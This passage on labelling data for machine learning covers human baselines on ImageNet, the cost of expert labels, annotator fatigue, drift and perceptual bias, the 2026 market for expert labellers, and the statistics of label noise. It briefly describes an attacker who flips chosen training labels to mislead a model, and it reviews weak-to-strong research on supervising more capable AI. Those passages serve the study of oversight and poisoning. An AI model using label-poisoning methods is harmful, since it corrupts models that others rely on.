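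Crowd workers could do this because the researchers had made the question easy by first collecting candidate pictures for each category from the internet. The workers only had to remove the wrong ones. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a German shepherd, but far fewer can choose the right category for an arbitrary photograph from a list of a thousand. Computer programs were given that harder task in the yearly ImageNet competition, which began in 2010.

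To measure how well a person would do at the competition task, the organisers needed people who had learned the categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports results for two such people. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among five guesses. The first person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of about 12.0%. Li and Deng write that people typically fail because they confuse similar categories (such as two breeds of corgi), don't know that a category exists, or have seen too few examples of it.

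The first annotator's 5.1% became the usual figure for human performance. GoogLeNet, the winning program in 2014, had an error rate of 6.7%, worse than the first annotator's but much better than the second's. In 2015 a program called ResNet reached 3.57%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* calls it the first to beat the human rate and notes that people sometimes describe this as "super-human" performance.

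With 1,500 images, chance alone could move the first annotator's score by about one percentage point either way, so ResNet probably did beat that person. The claim that it beat humans in general is weaker, because the two annotators' scores were seven points apart. On the 204 images they both labelled, the human error rate was 2.4% if an answer counts as correct when either of them got it right, although that amounts to only five mistakes. The comparison between people and machines rested on fewer than 2,000 labels from two people, whereas the organisers collected 14 million easy labels from crowd workers.

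Questions about medical images are harder to simplify. For their study of retina specialists, Krause and colleagues at Google had more than 1.6 million photographs, from 238,610 people, to train their model. They wrote that it would be "prohibitively expensive" to have American ophthalmologists relabel them all. At 30 seconds a label and $100 an hour, one label per photograph would cost about $1.3 million, and three would cost $4 million.

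The researchers mostly used existing grades. The clinics that supplied many of the photographs had a grading centre, whose staff looked at three photographs of an eye together and gave the eye a single grade. The researchers copied that grade onto each photograph. Some of the copied grades must have been wrong for the individual photograph, since a lesion near the edge of the retina might appear in only one of the three. An earlier project had also collected grades from ophthalmologists for some of the photographs. The researchers trained the model to predict the two kinds of grade separately, so that it would not treat them as interchangeable.

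The retina specialists' adjudicated grades covered only 3,737 of the development photographs, about 0.2%. The team used these grades to choose between versions of the model, for example to decide how detailed the input photographs should be, rather than to train its parameters. This approach needs few expensive labels, but it gives each one a lot of influence. A mistake that the specialists made consistently could have affected the choice of a model trained on 1.6 million photographs.

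### Fatigue and drift

The formula for hours treats the last label of the day as equal to the first. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 qualified and trainee radiologists look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before a day of clinical reading and once after it. The average area under the ROC curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This means that, given one fractured and one intact bone, the readers would have ranked the intact one as more likely to be fractured 14.8% of the time after the workday, up from 11.5% before it.

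That is a modest loss for training labels, but on a test set two models' scores may differ by only a few percentage points.

Drift is a gradual change in the standard an annotator applies, and it can happen even when the annotator isn't tired. After seeing several thousand healthy retinas, a grader might start to treat faint marks as disease, or might stop looking for them. If the grader labels one clinic's photographs in March and another's in June, the drift becomes a systematic difference between the two clinics' labels, which a model can learn. Shuffling the photographs beforehand spreads the same errors evenly over both clinics.

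A developer can detect drift by slipping some early items back into the queue later. Mistakes and indecision will change some grades anyway, but drift would show up as changes mostly in one direction, such as towards more severe grades.

Land and colleagues found that the behaviour of Galaxy Zoo's volunteers also varied detectably from month to month, especially when a newsletter brought a surge of visitors to the site. Some of this variation may have come from a change in who was voting. When the researchers used mirror images to test whether volunteers favoured one direction of spiral over the other, they could not fairly compare new votes on the mirror images with old votes on the originals because of this variation. They therefore collected votes on black-and-white copies of the originals at the same time.

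This check covered 91,303 galaxies, with three altered images of each and an average of 22 votes per image. The volunteers supplied these votes, about six million in total, in under six weeks. Experts taking 30 seconds a label would have needed 50,000 hours. A project that can barely pay for one set of expert labels is unlikely to pay for a second set to find errors in the first.

### The market for expert labels in 2026

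Routine labelling has become cheaper, and much of it no longer needs a person. *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (母, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes the change in Jiangsu province. An annotator in Xuzhou draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in laser scans of roads, and earns from a few hundredths to a little over a tenth of a yuan per box (at most a couple of US cents). Annotators once needed five minutes to label an image. Software now draws the boxes first, and a person corrects them in one minute.

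The head of one labelling company told the newspaper that automation can replace about 85% of manual labelling in mature fields such as driving and industrial inspection. He sells data services and so has reason to be optimistic about automation, but other companies' accounts are consistent with his claim. At its peak last year, one Xuzhou business had more than 100 employees and monthly revenue of over a million yuan. It now has just over 20 full-time staff and monthly revenue of a little over 100,000 yuan.

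Specialists are scarce in the same province. Labelling medical images requires knowledge of anatomy, and labelling dialect recordings requires knowledge of linguistics. One project involving engineering drawings paid 100 yuan (about $15) per label, roughly a thousand times the price of a box on a road scan, and people without the right training could not label the drawings at all. Monthly pay in the industry ranges from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $300 to $7,400).

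In the United States, the growth has been in expert work for companies that build language models. Software developers can often check a program by running it, but an article excerpted by beSpacific points out that no comparable test exists for the quality of a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. These criteria are a kind of label, because the companies use them to decide which of a model's answers count as right.

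One of the largest suppliers is Mercor, a company in San Francisco that recruits professionals and sells their work to AI developers. In July 2026 it advertised for experienced financial advisers at $90 to $150 an hour, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026). The advisers would audit how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's appetite for risk and plans withdrawals in retirement. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also found rates of $150 an hour and above across the industry. It describes workers who include lawyers, investment bankers, programmers and journalists. Some had lost their jobs or could not find enough work, some were recent graduates with advanced degrees, and others did the work alongside a full-time job.

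Demand for expert labels has grown quickly. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, and in November investors valued the company at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). Most of its work so far has been for the leading AI developers.

The number of experts involved is less clear. Mercor's chief executive refers to "more than five million experts in our network" in a company announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. If both figures are right, fewer than one in a hundred members of the network are working at any given time.

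The daily figure works out at about $133 per contractor. Someone on $100 an hour would earn that in 80 minutes, so either most contractors work short days or many of them earn much less than the financial advisers.

At $100 an hour, $4 million buys 40,000 hours, enough to label the million photographs from the start of this section in less than a day. The million long reports would take 225 days of everything Mercor pays for, assuming every contractor was qualified to judge them. Many would not be, because expertise does not transfer between fields. Foody counts more than 800 US occupations with tasks on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. Dividing 30,000 people evenly among them would leave fewer than 40 in each.

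Working conditions can also affect the labels. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the article that beSpacific excerpted, describes a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote sample questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later said it was cancelled.

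Her next offer, to evaluate chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday. Training began at 6.30 that evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. After just losing one project without warning, she worked until she had to sleep. This is one person's account and may not be typical. But people who expect a project to disappear have good reason to work as many hours as they can while it lasts, and the radiologists' results suggest that they will be less accurate as a result.

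### Asking fewer questions

If labels are expensive, a developer can try to reduce the number needed by using active learning. The developer trains a model on a small labelled set and runs it on unlabelled items. Experts then label the items the model classifies with the least confidence, the developer retrains the model on the larger set, and the cycle repeats. The experts skip items the model already classifies with confidence, because labels for those would probably improve it little.

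For example, suppose a program has ranked a million retinal photographs from least to most damaged, and the developer wants to find the point below which every photograph is "healthy" and above which every photograph is "diseased". The expert first labels photograph 500,000. If the label is "diseased", the boundary is in the lower half, and if it is "healthy", the boundary is in the upper half. The expert then labels the middle photograph of the remaining half, and so on. Each label halves the range, and since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 labels are enough to find the exact boundary.

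A developer who chose photographs at random would need around 2,000 labels on average to narrow the boundary down to a range of about 1,000 photographs, compared with ten labels if each one halved the range.

The saving depends on every answer being right. Suppose that almost all the photographs are diseased, so the true boundary is near the bottom of the line, but the expert mistakenly labels photograph 500,000 "healthy". The search then continues only in the upper half. The expert correctly labels the next 19 photographs "diseased", and the search ends at photograph 500,001, so one wrong answer has misplaced the boundary by about half the items. With 2,000 randomly chosen labels, a single mistake would hardly matter, because hundreds of correct labels around it would outweigh it.

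Even occasional mistakes can cause trouble. An expert who is wrong 10% of the time, at random, has only a 12% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly. If the developer put each question to three such experts and took the majority answer, the chance would rise to 57%. With five experts, it would be 84%. Five experts would supply 100 labels instead of 20, which is still very few for a million photographs.

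If the expert gives one wrong answer, the search always ends right beside the mislabelled photograph, so the final boundary is off by the distance between that photograph and the true boundary. A mistake on a borderline case therefore leaves the result nearly right. The most damaging mistakes are on photographs far from the boundary, which ought to be easy to label, but an expert might still press the wrong button or mistake a smudge on the lens for a lesion.

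Real items seldom come in such a neat order, and a model usually has to weigh many features at once. Its later selections still depend on the earlier labels, so a wrong label can lead it to select uninformative items. Active learning also tends to pick borderline items, on which experts agree least, as the HealthBench physicians did. Experts are therefore likely to make more errors on the selected items than on a random sample. For the same reason, developers can't use these items as a fair test set and have to pay for a separate random sample.

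ImageNet's organisers used a related shortcut for another of their competitions, in which programs had to find every object in a picture. They needed to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of 400,000 images, which meant 80 million answers. To avoid asking for each one, they started with general questions. An annotator would say whether the picture contained an animal, then a mammal, and only then a cat. A "no" to the first question rules out horses, dogs, cats and birds at once, so a mistaken "no" removes every animal in the picture from the labels.

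In the example with the line of photographs, the search always ends beside the mislabelled photograph, so the developer can check for a mistake by asking the expert again about the two photographs on either side of the final boundary. This takes only two more answers. It will probably expose the mistake if the expert pressed the wrong button the first time, but if the expert took a smudge for a lesion, the second answer will probably be wrong too, because the smudge is still there.

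## Random and systematic errors in training labels

A model can recover from random errors in its training labels, even when they are very common, because correct labels on similar items outnumber the wrong ones. But it learns systematic errors along with the correct patterns. The third premise is that experts' remaining errors are few and unsystematic. It therefore matters much more that the errors are unsystematic than that they are few.

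### Random errors

Consider a task with two classes, positive and negative. Let p be the probability that an item with a certain appearance is really positive. For a photograph with an obvious lesion, p is close to 1, and for a blurred one it may be near one half. Suppose that the annotator writes down the wrong class with probability r, regardless of the item. A positive label can then arise in two ways. Either the item is positive and the annotator is right, which has probability (1 − r)p, or the item is negative and the annotator is wrong, which has probability r(1 − p). Adding the two gives q, the probability of a positive label:

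q = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r.

A model that fits the labels learns q instead of p. If p is one half, q is also one half, whatever r is. If r is below one half, q rises with p, so q is above one half exactly when p is. A model that calls an item positive whenever a positive label is more likely than not will therefore make the same decisions as if every label had been correct.

The model's probabilities will be off, though. With r = 0.2, an eye with a 90% chance of disease has only a 74% chance of a "disease" label, so a doctor using the model's output to weigh up a treatment would underestimate the risk. Anyone who knew r could correct this by computing p = (q − r)/(1 − 2r). When r is one half, q is one half for every item and the labels are useless, and when r is above one half, the model learns the opposite of the truth.

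Random errors also increase the amount of data a model needs. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrated this with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. Now and then the official overlooks a stash, or catches an innocent person whose luggage someone else has used. The official then chooses, from a list of possible rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest search results. A rule with a true error rate of d disagrees with the results at a rate of

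r + (1 − 2r)d.

As Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out, this keeps the rules in the right order, since a better rule still disagrees less often. But it moves them closer together. If r is 0.4, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the results and a rule that is wrong a tenth of the time disagrees with 42%. With correct labels, the gap would have been ten points instead of two. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so random errors multiply the data requirement by roughly 1/(1 − 2r)²:

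| Labels randomly wrong | Data needed, compared with almost no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

Error-free labels have a further advantage, because the official can discard any rule that disagrees with even one of them. About 55 such examples are enough to pick, with 98% confidence, a rule that is at least 80% accurate from a list of 1,000. If some labels are wrong, a single disagreement might eliminate the correct rule, so the official has to count disagreements instead. Diochnos's guarantee then requires about 1,600 examples at an error rate of 20%. These figures cover the worst case, and a real learner may need far fewer examples.

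Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network on images of handwritten digits whose true labels they knew. They corrupted the training labels once, before training began, so that the network could not average out the errors by seeing the same image with different labels. Trained on correct labels, the network misclassified 1.01% of the test images. When they changed each label to one of the nine other digits with probability 0.5, the error rate rose only to 2.29%. With probability 0.8, it rose to 8.23%.

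The network could tolerate more than 50% errors because there were ten classes. When 80% of the labels are wrong, an image of a 3 still has a 20% chance of the label "3" and only about a 9% chance of each other label. The correct label remains the most common one until 90% of the labels are wrong. Guan and colleagues found that the error rate rose sharply only when the teacher was extremely unreliable.

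They also estimated, from how much information each label carries, that 60,000 labels with 80% of them wrong should be worth about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results, so the errors had wasted about 98% of the labelling. A developer might accept that loss if each label costs a cent, but not if an ophthalmologist has to supply it.

### Errors in one direction

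Experts often make one kind of error more than the other. The retina specialists whom Krause and colleagues studied missed many diseased eyes but almost never labeled a healthy eye diseased. Suppose that an annotator misses 30% of positive items, at random, and never labels a negative item positive. An item with probability p of being positive is then labeled positive with probability 0.7p, which is above one half only if p is above about 71%. A model that fits these labels and predicts the more likely label will call a patient with a 65% chance of disease healthy.

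This annotator could look very accurate. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the annotator mislabels about 30 of them and is right 97% of the time. An annotator who makes random errors at a rate of 20% mislabels about 200 patients and is right 80% of the time. With enough data, the second annotator's labels still lead to better decisions, because only the first annotator's labels move the cutoff. The difference affects only patients whose photographs leave doubt. If every photograph showed for certain whether the patient was ill, so that p was always 0 or 1, a model could learn the right decisions from either annotator.

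More generally, if an annotator misses a share a of the positives and raises false alarms on a share b of the negatives, then

q = (1 − a − b)p + b,

and, provided that a + b is below 1, the model calls an item positive when

p > (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b).

When a and b are equal, the cutoff is one half, as before. One of the retina specialists had a sensitivity of 74.4% and a specificity of 99.3%. If that specialist had missed diseased eyes at random, a model trained on the specialist's labels would have reported disease only when the chance of it was at least 67%.

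A developer who knows the miss rate can easily correct for this kind of error. Since q still rises with p, the model ranks patients in the right order, and only the cutoff is wrong. For the annotator who misses 30% of positives, lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.35 gives the same decisions as correct labels would. Finding the miss rate is harder. Developers can compare several annotators' labels to estimate a confusion matrix for each annotator, but only by making further assumptions about the annotators' errors.

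### Errors concentrated on one kind of item

A single cutoff does not work when the annotator's miss rate depends on what the item looks like. Among eyes that look alike, a 30% chance of a "disease" label could mean that 30% are diseased, or that all of them are and the annotator usually overlooks the lesion.

A model can learn the correct diagnoses even when some kinds of photograph are harder to label than others. If the photographs are clear enough to settle the diagnosis, and the annotator is right more often than wrong on every kind, most labels on each kind are correct. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data can learn from that majority.

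But when an annotator is wrong more often than right on one kind of item, more data makes the model more likely to learn the wrong answer. Suppose an annotator misses the disease in 70% of eyes whose only sign of it is a single faint microaneurysm. A program that goes by the majority of labels on such eyes has about a 16% chance of reaching the right answer if it has seen five of them, and less than a one in 10,000 chance if it has seen 101.

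The annotator's overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. If these eyes make up 2% of the photographs and the other labels are all correct, the annotator is right 98.6% of the time.

An attacker who chooses which training labels to flip can mislead a model with few wrong labels. Diochnos describes an attacker who wants a model to be wrong on at least 10% of items. The attacker picks kinds of items that together make up about 10% of the data and flips just over half the labels on each. For the simple class of rules in this example, that takes little more than 5% of all the labels. If the attacker can change each label only with a fixed probability below one half, wrong labels can no longer outnumber correct ones on any kind of item. Diochnos shows that a learner with enough data can still succeed in this case, even if the probability is close to one half. An annotator with a blind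 spot unintentionally resembles the first attacker, because the wrong labels are concentrated on particular kinds of items.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose that an annotator labels photographs with obvious lesions "disease" and all the others "no disease", including 50 that show a small dark dot. If the dots are dust on the camera lens, every label is correct, but if they are microaneurysms, the annotator has missed 50 cases. The photographs and labels are identical in both cases.

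Training uses only the photographs and the labels, so it produces the same model in both worlds, but the model is right about the dots only in the first. More labels from the same annotator, or from a colleague with the same training, could also be identical in both worlds. Any method of assessing the annotator from this evidence alone must therefore give the same result in both, and that result will be wrong in one of them.

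The share of eyes an annotator labels "disease" does not, by itself, show whether the annotator is missing cases. If the annotator gives that label to 7% of eyes, then 7% may be diseased, or 10% may be diseased and the annotator may be missing three in ten of them.

This seems to contradict a result by Angluin and Laird, who proved that a learner can estimate the rate of random errors from the labels alone. The correct rule disagrees with the labels only where the labels are wrong, so the lowest disagreement rate of any rule on the list is an estimate of the error rate. The method assumes that the errors are random and that the correct rule is on the list. In the example of the dots, a rule that treats dots as harmless fits the labels perfectly, so the estimated error rate is zero in both worlds.

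Using several annotators does not remove the difficulty. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) constructed two worlds in which each of two imperfect labellers answers every question the same way in both worlds. The best results come from giving more weight to the first labeller in one world and to the second in the other. Li and Cai also showed that, without any correct labels, any method for telling whether a model has become more accurate than the labeller whose answers it was trained on has at least an even chance of being wrong in one of the two worlds.

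Resolving the ambiguity requires evidence from outside the labels, though perhaps not much. For the kind of model Li and Cai analysed, the number of correct labels needed to choose between labellers depends on how many labellers there are and how their answers differ, not on the size of the model. In the example of the dots, wiping the lens and photographing a few of the patients again might be enough.

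### Large networks and random errors

The argument for tolerating random errors depends on the model combining evidence from many similar items. But a large network may have enough parameters to fit each label separately, including the wrong ones.

In an extreme case, a program stores all its training items and gives each new item the label of the most similar one. If 20% of the stored labels are randomly wrong, the program will be wrong on about 20% of new items. Collecting more data will not help, because each answer still depends on one label. If the program instead used the majority label of the nine most similar items, and all nine truly belonged to the new item's class, its error rate would drop to about 2%.

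In *Perceptual quality-based model training under annotator label uncertainty*, Zhou, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) trained a larger network than Guan's on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Real annotators had mislabeled about 40% of the training images. Training on these labels instead of clean ones lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 64.0% on degraded test images and from 44.6% to 35.5% on rotated ones.

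These losses are much larger than the 1.3 percentage points that Guan's network lost when half its labels were wrong. But the photographs were harder to classify than digits, and the test images differed from the training images. People also tend to confuse particular categories, so their errors were probably not random. Training the network on an equal number of random errors would have helped to show how much of the loss came from memorisation and how much from bias, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

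The objection is strongest when a network is large for the amount of data and trains until it fits every label. Developers can reduce memorisation by stopping training earlier, penalising complicated solutions or collecting more data. None of these reliably removes a systematic error, because a model can learn the error as a general pattern without memorising any labels.

### Strong models with weak teachers

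Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model can sometimes become much better than its annotator, which one would not expect if models learn their annotators' systematic errors. The OpenAI researchers wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the human annotator. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new items, and then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

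They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

In one experiment with photographs, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, and the student trained on the teacher's labels reached 64.2%. With correct labels, the student would have reached 74.9%, so it recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or about 42%. On language tasks such as judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

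The two-worlds argument does not rule this out, because the students had already learned a great deal from data other than the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels mainly drew out knowledge the students already had. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly attributes the gains to differences in what the teacher and the student had learned.

Burns and colleagues also compared equally accurate labels with different kinds of errors. In one experiment, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly. The student hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the teacher's original labels. The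 student was roughly as accurate as the teacher had been before this change, so it had removed the random errors and kept the teacher's own mistakes.

In a more extreme test, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every question, so the student could trivially copy it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The researchers had also developed a training method that rewards a student for being confident in its own answer, even when it contradicts the label. With this method, the share recovered was about 0.8 on the original tasks but only 0.046 in this test.

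Li and Cai's mathematical analysis explains why equally accurate teachers can lead to such different results. A student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of labels both have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with the first set and 6 with the second, so the second student is worse than its teacher. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that students often do worse than their teachers when the data change between training and use.

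In a later study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better training methods, using two small language models as teacher and student. Two human researchers had spent a week adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming.

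The student never trained on correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score based on correct labels each time. These scores gave the agents evidence about which methods worked that a developer with only the teacher's labels would not have.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each item and, where the teacher seems unreliable, relies more on the student's initial judgment. The gain was half a percentage point, within the margin of error. On the production data, the student's initial judgment was too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers thought a better way of questioning the model might have helped.

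Models may find it harder to avoid copying the errors of human annotators than those of the small models in these experiments. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, apparently because one model's errors are difficult for another to reproduce. They warned that this might not hold for human errors, since future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave. Some human errors are also very simple. If annotators labeled every small dot as dust, a network could easily learn to do the same, unless it had learned from some other source what a microaneurysm looks like.

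## Perceptual biases of annotators

An annotator might label every small dot on a retinal photograph as dust for several reasons. If nobody taught the annotator what a microaneurysm looks like, the cause is ignorance, and a lesson with examples should correct it. If the annotator is working too fast, the cause is carelessness, and the same photograph will often get a different label the second time. Or the annotator may see the lesion but think that a single one does not justify sending the patient to a specialist. The developer can detect this difference in values by asking for a description of the picture instead of a label.

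An annotator with a perceptual bias knows the rule, wants to apply it and agrees about what should count, but still keeps mistaking, for example, a certain kind of dot for dust. Repeating the rule does not help, and extra care may not either.

Such errors are common in medicine. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review from January 2026, reports that nearly half of all missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images, and classes these as perceptual errors. That share may be too high, because a faint shadow is easier to find when the radiologist already knows where the tumour grew.

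Some perceptual biases come from the item itself, as when a lesion is tiny or resembles something harmless. Others come from how the developer presents the item. An annotator's judgment can depend on the previous image, how common the target is, the position of the buttons, or a label a machine has already suggested.

Background information can have the same effect. Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, imagine telling annotators about an untested theory that some kinds of solar activity are more frequent in the sun's northern hemisphere. The annotators might then label activity by its location instead of its shape, which would make the labels useless for testing the theory. The guide also recommends an "uncertain" option, because annotators forced to choose between two classes may pick at random or follow a bias.

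### Discrimination and readiness to say yes

Two annotators who are equally good at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones can still produce very different labels if one says "disease" more readily. Signal detection theory separates this skill from the readiness to say "disease". It assumes that each photograph gives the annotator an impression of how diseased the eye looks, which can be placed on a single scale. Impressions from healthy eyes form a bell curve, and those from diseased eyes form another of the same width, higher up the scale but overlapping the first. The annotator says "disease" whenever the impression is above a cutoff.

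The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the annotator can tell the two kinds of eye apart. The criterion, c, is how far the cutoff lies above the midpoint between the peaks. A positive criterion means that the annotator is reluctant to say "disease", and a negative one means that the annotator says it readily. With H for the share of diseased eyes labelled "disease" and F for the share of healthy eyes labelled "disease",

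d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The table shows three annotators who all have a d′ of 2. The last column gives their accuracy on 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show disease.

| Criterion | Diseased eyes labelled "disease" | Healthy eyes labelled "disease" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
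| −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 72% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 91% |

The annotator who misses the most disease has the highest accuracy, because healthy eyes are so much more common. In this model, if a share p of the eyes is diseased, the criterion that gives the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′.

This is zero when half the eyes are diseased, and it rises as disease becomes rarer.

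The six doctors tested by Krause and colleagues discriminated well (d′ of about 2.7 to 3.4), and all were reluctant to report disease (criteria of about 0.6 to 0.9). About 12% of the photographs showed moderate or worse retinopathy. At that rate, a doctor with a d′ of 3 would make the fewest errors with a criterion of about 0.7. So the doctors' many misses and few false alarms are roughly what one would expect from people trying to make as few mistakes as possible.

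Adjusting the criterion to how common the disease is may be sensible in a clinic, but it is a problem for labeling because the label on a borderline photograph then depends on which other photographs are in the queue.

Both numbers are averages over all the items, so neither can reveal a blind spot for small dots.

### The pull of the previous image

Annotators usually look at many images in a row, and each image can affect how the next one looks. Psychologists call this serial dependence. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) tested 13 radiologists recruited at a conference in Chicago. On each trial, a grey blob representing a lesion appeared for half a second on a section of a real mammogram. The radiologist then adjusted a second blob until it seemed to match. The blobs came from a ring of 147 shapes, each slightly different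 from its neighbours, so the researchers could measure the size and direction of every error.

Over 255 trials, the radiologists' answers were on average about 13% of the way from the correct shape towards the previous one when the two shapes were fairly similar. For example, if the previous shape was ten steps away on the ring, the answer was off by about 1.3 steps in that direction. Twelve of the 13 radiologists showed this bias. Eleven students with no medical training showed about the same bias, 14%, so expertise did not reduce it. As a check, the researchers compared each answer with the next shape, which the radiologist had not yet seen, and found no bias towards it.

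The effect was small compared with the radiologists' other errors, since their answers were off by 9.2 steps on average. The task was also artificial. Radiologists reading a mammogram usually take about two seconds to fix on the first mass, and longer viewing can push judgments the other way. After looking at images of fatty breast tissue, for example, people see an intermediate image as denser than it is. Manassi and colleagues had not tested whether the pull occurs in everyday reading.

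If the previous image biases an annotator's judgment of the current one, the damage depends on how the developer orders the images. When each annotator sees them in a different random order, the biases go in different directions and act much like random error. But if all annotators see the images in the same order, they are biased in the same direction, and the error is hard to detect because their labels agree.

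### Personal habits of seeing

Wang, Manassi and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images*, reanalysed the same data to test whether each radiologist misjudged particular shapes in a consistent way. They randomly split each radiologist's trials into two halves and compared the errors on each group of neighbouring shapes. Errors in the two halves correlated at 0.37 on average when both came from the same radiologist, but at only 0.22 when they came from different radiologists. The radiologists therefore shared some biases but also had individual ones.

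The students' figures were lower, at 0.30 and 0.17, so their errors were less consistent than the radiologists', although they could tell the shapes apart about as well.

In a second experiment, seven radiologists rated how real 100 images of lesions looked. Half were real CT scans, and a neural network had generated the others. The radiologists could hardly tell them apart, with an average d′ of 0.27. Even so, a person's judgments of such images can be stable. When the radiologists rated 39 of the images again, each radiologist's errors on the two occasions correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.22 between different radiologists.

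The figure of 0.56 may overstate how much these opinions were about particular images. A radiologist who tended to call everything real would, both times, have made small errors on all the real scans and large errors on all the generated ones. Wang and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to cover the full range, but that would not have removed this tendency.

Developers often check annotators by giving them the same items twice. This catches carelessness, but an annotator with a stable bias will pass.

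### Rare targets

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer see very little of it. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 positive and 50 negative cases into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in everyday work than in the single session.

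Everyday work also differs from a research session in other ways, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, varied how common the target was within a single task. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. In each run, half of the first 120 cells were blasts, but only a fifth of the next 240 were. Each participant did one run with feedback on whether each answer was right and one run without.

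With feedback, people became more reluctant to say "blast" when blasts were rarer. The novices' average criterion rose from about 0 to 0.55 and the professionals' from about 0 to 0.27, while d′ hardly changed. For a professional with average scores, this shift means missing roughly 30% of blasts instead of 22%. The feedback was based on the answers of three specialists, who had all agreed on only 547 of the 748 images, so some of it may have been wrong.

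A change of criterion can outlast the task that caused it. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analysed answers from 803 users of a medical labelling app, who sorted pictures of skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles. After a block of 80 pictures with feedback, users were more reluctant to say "melanoma" in their next block if 20% of the pictures had been melanomas, and more willing to say it if 50% had been. The effect did not measurably fade over the next block, even when users returned to the app a day or more later. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on later ones.

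Developers often train annotators on practice items with known answers. The practice set may contain far more positive items than the real queue, because it's convenient to have enough examples of each class. Wolfe's results suggest that annotators could carry the criterion they learn in training into the real work, where nobody corrects them.

### Categories that widen

People sometimes react to rarity in the opposite way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), college students judged whether coloured dots were blue. According to Live Science's *Are These Dots Purple, Blue or Proof That Humans Will Never Be Happy?*, the 1,000 dots ranged from very blue to very purple, with equal numbers from each end in the first 200 trials. When blue dots later became rare, the students began to call purple dots blue.

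The same thing happened with other categories. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous ones unethical. The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

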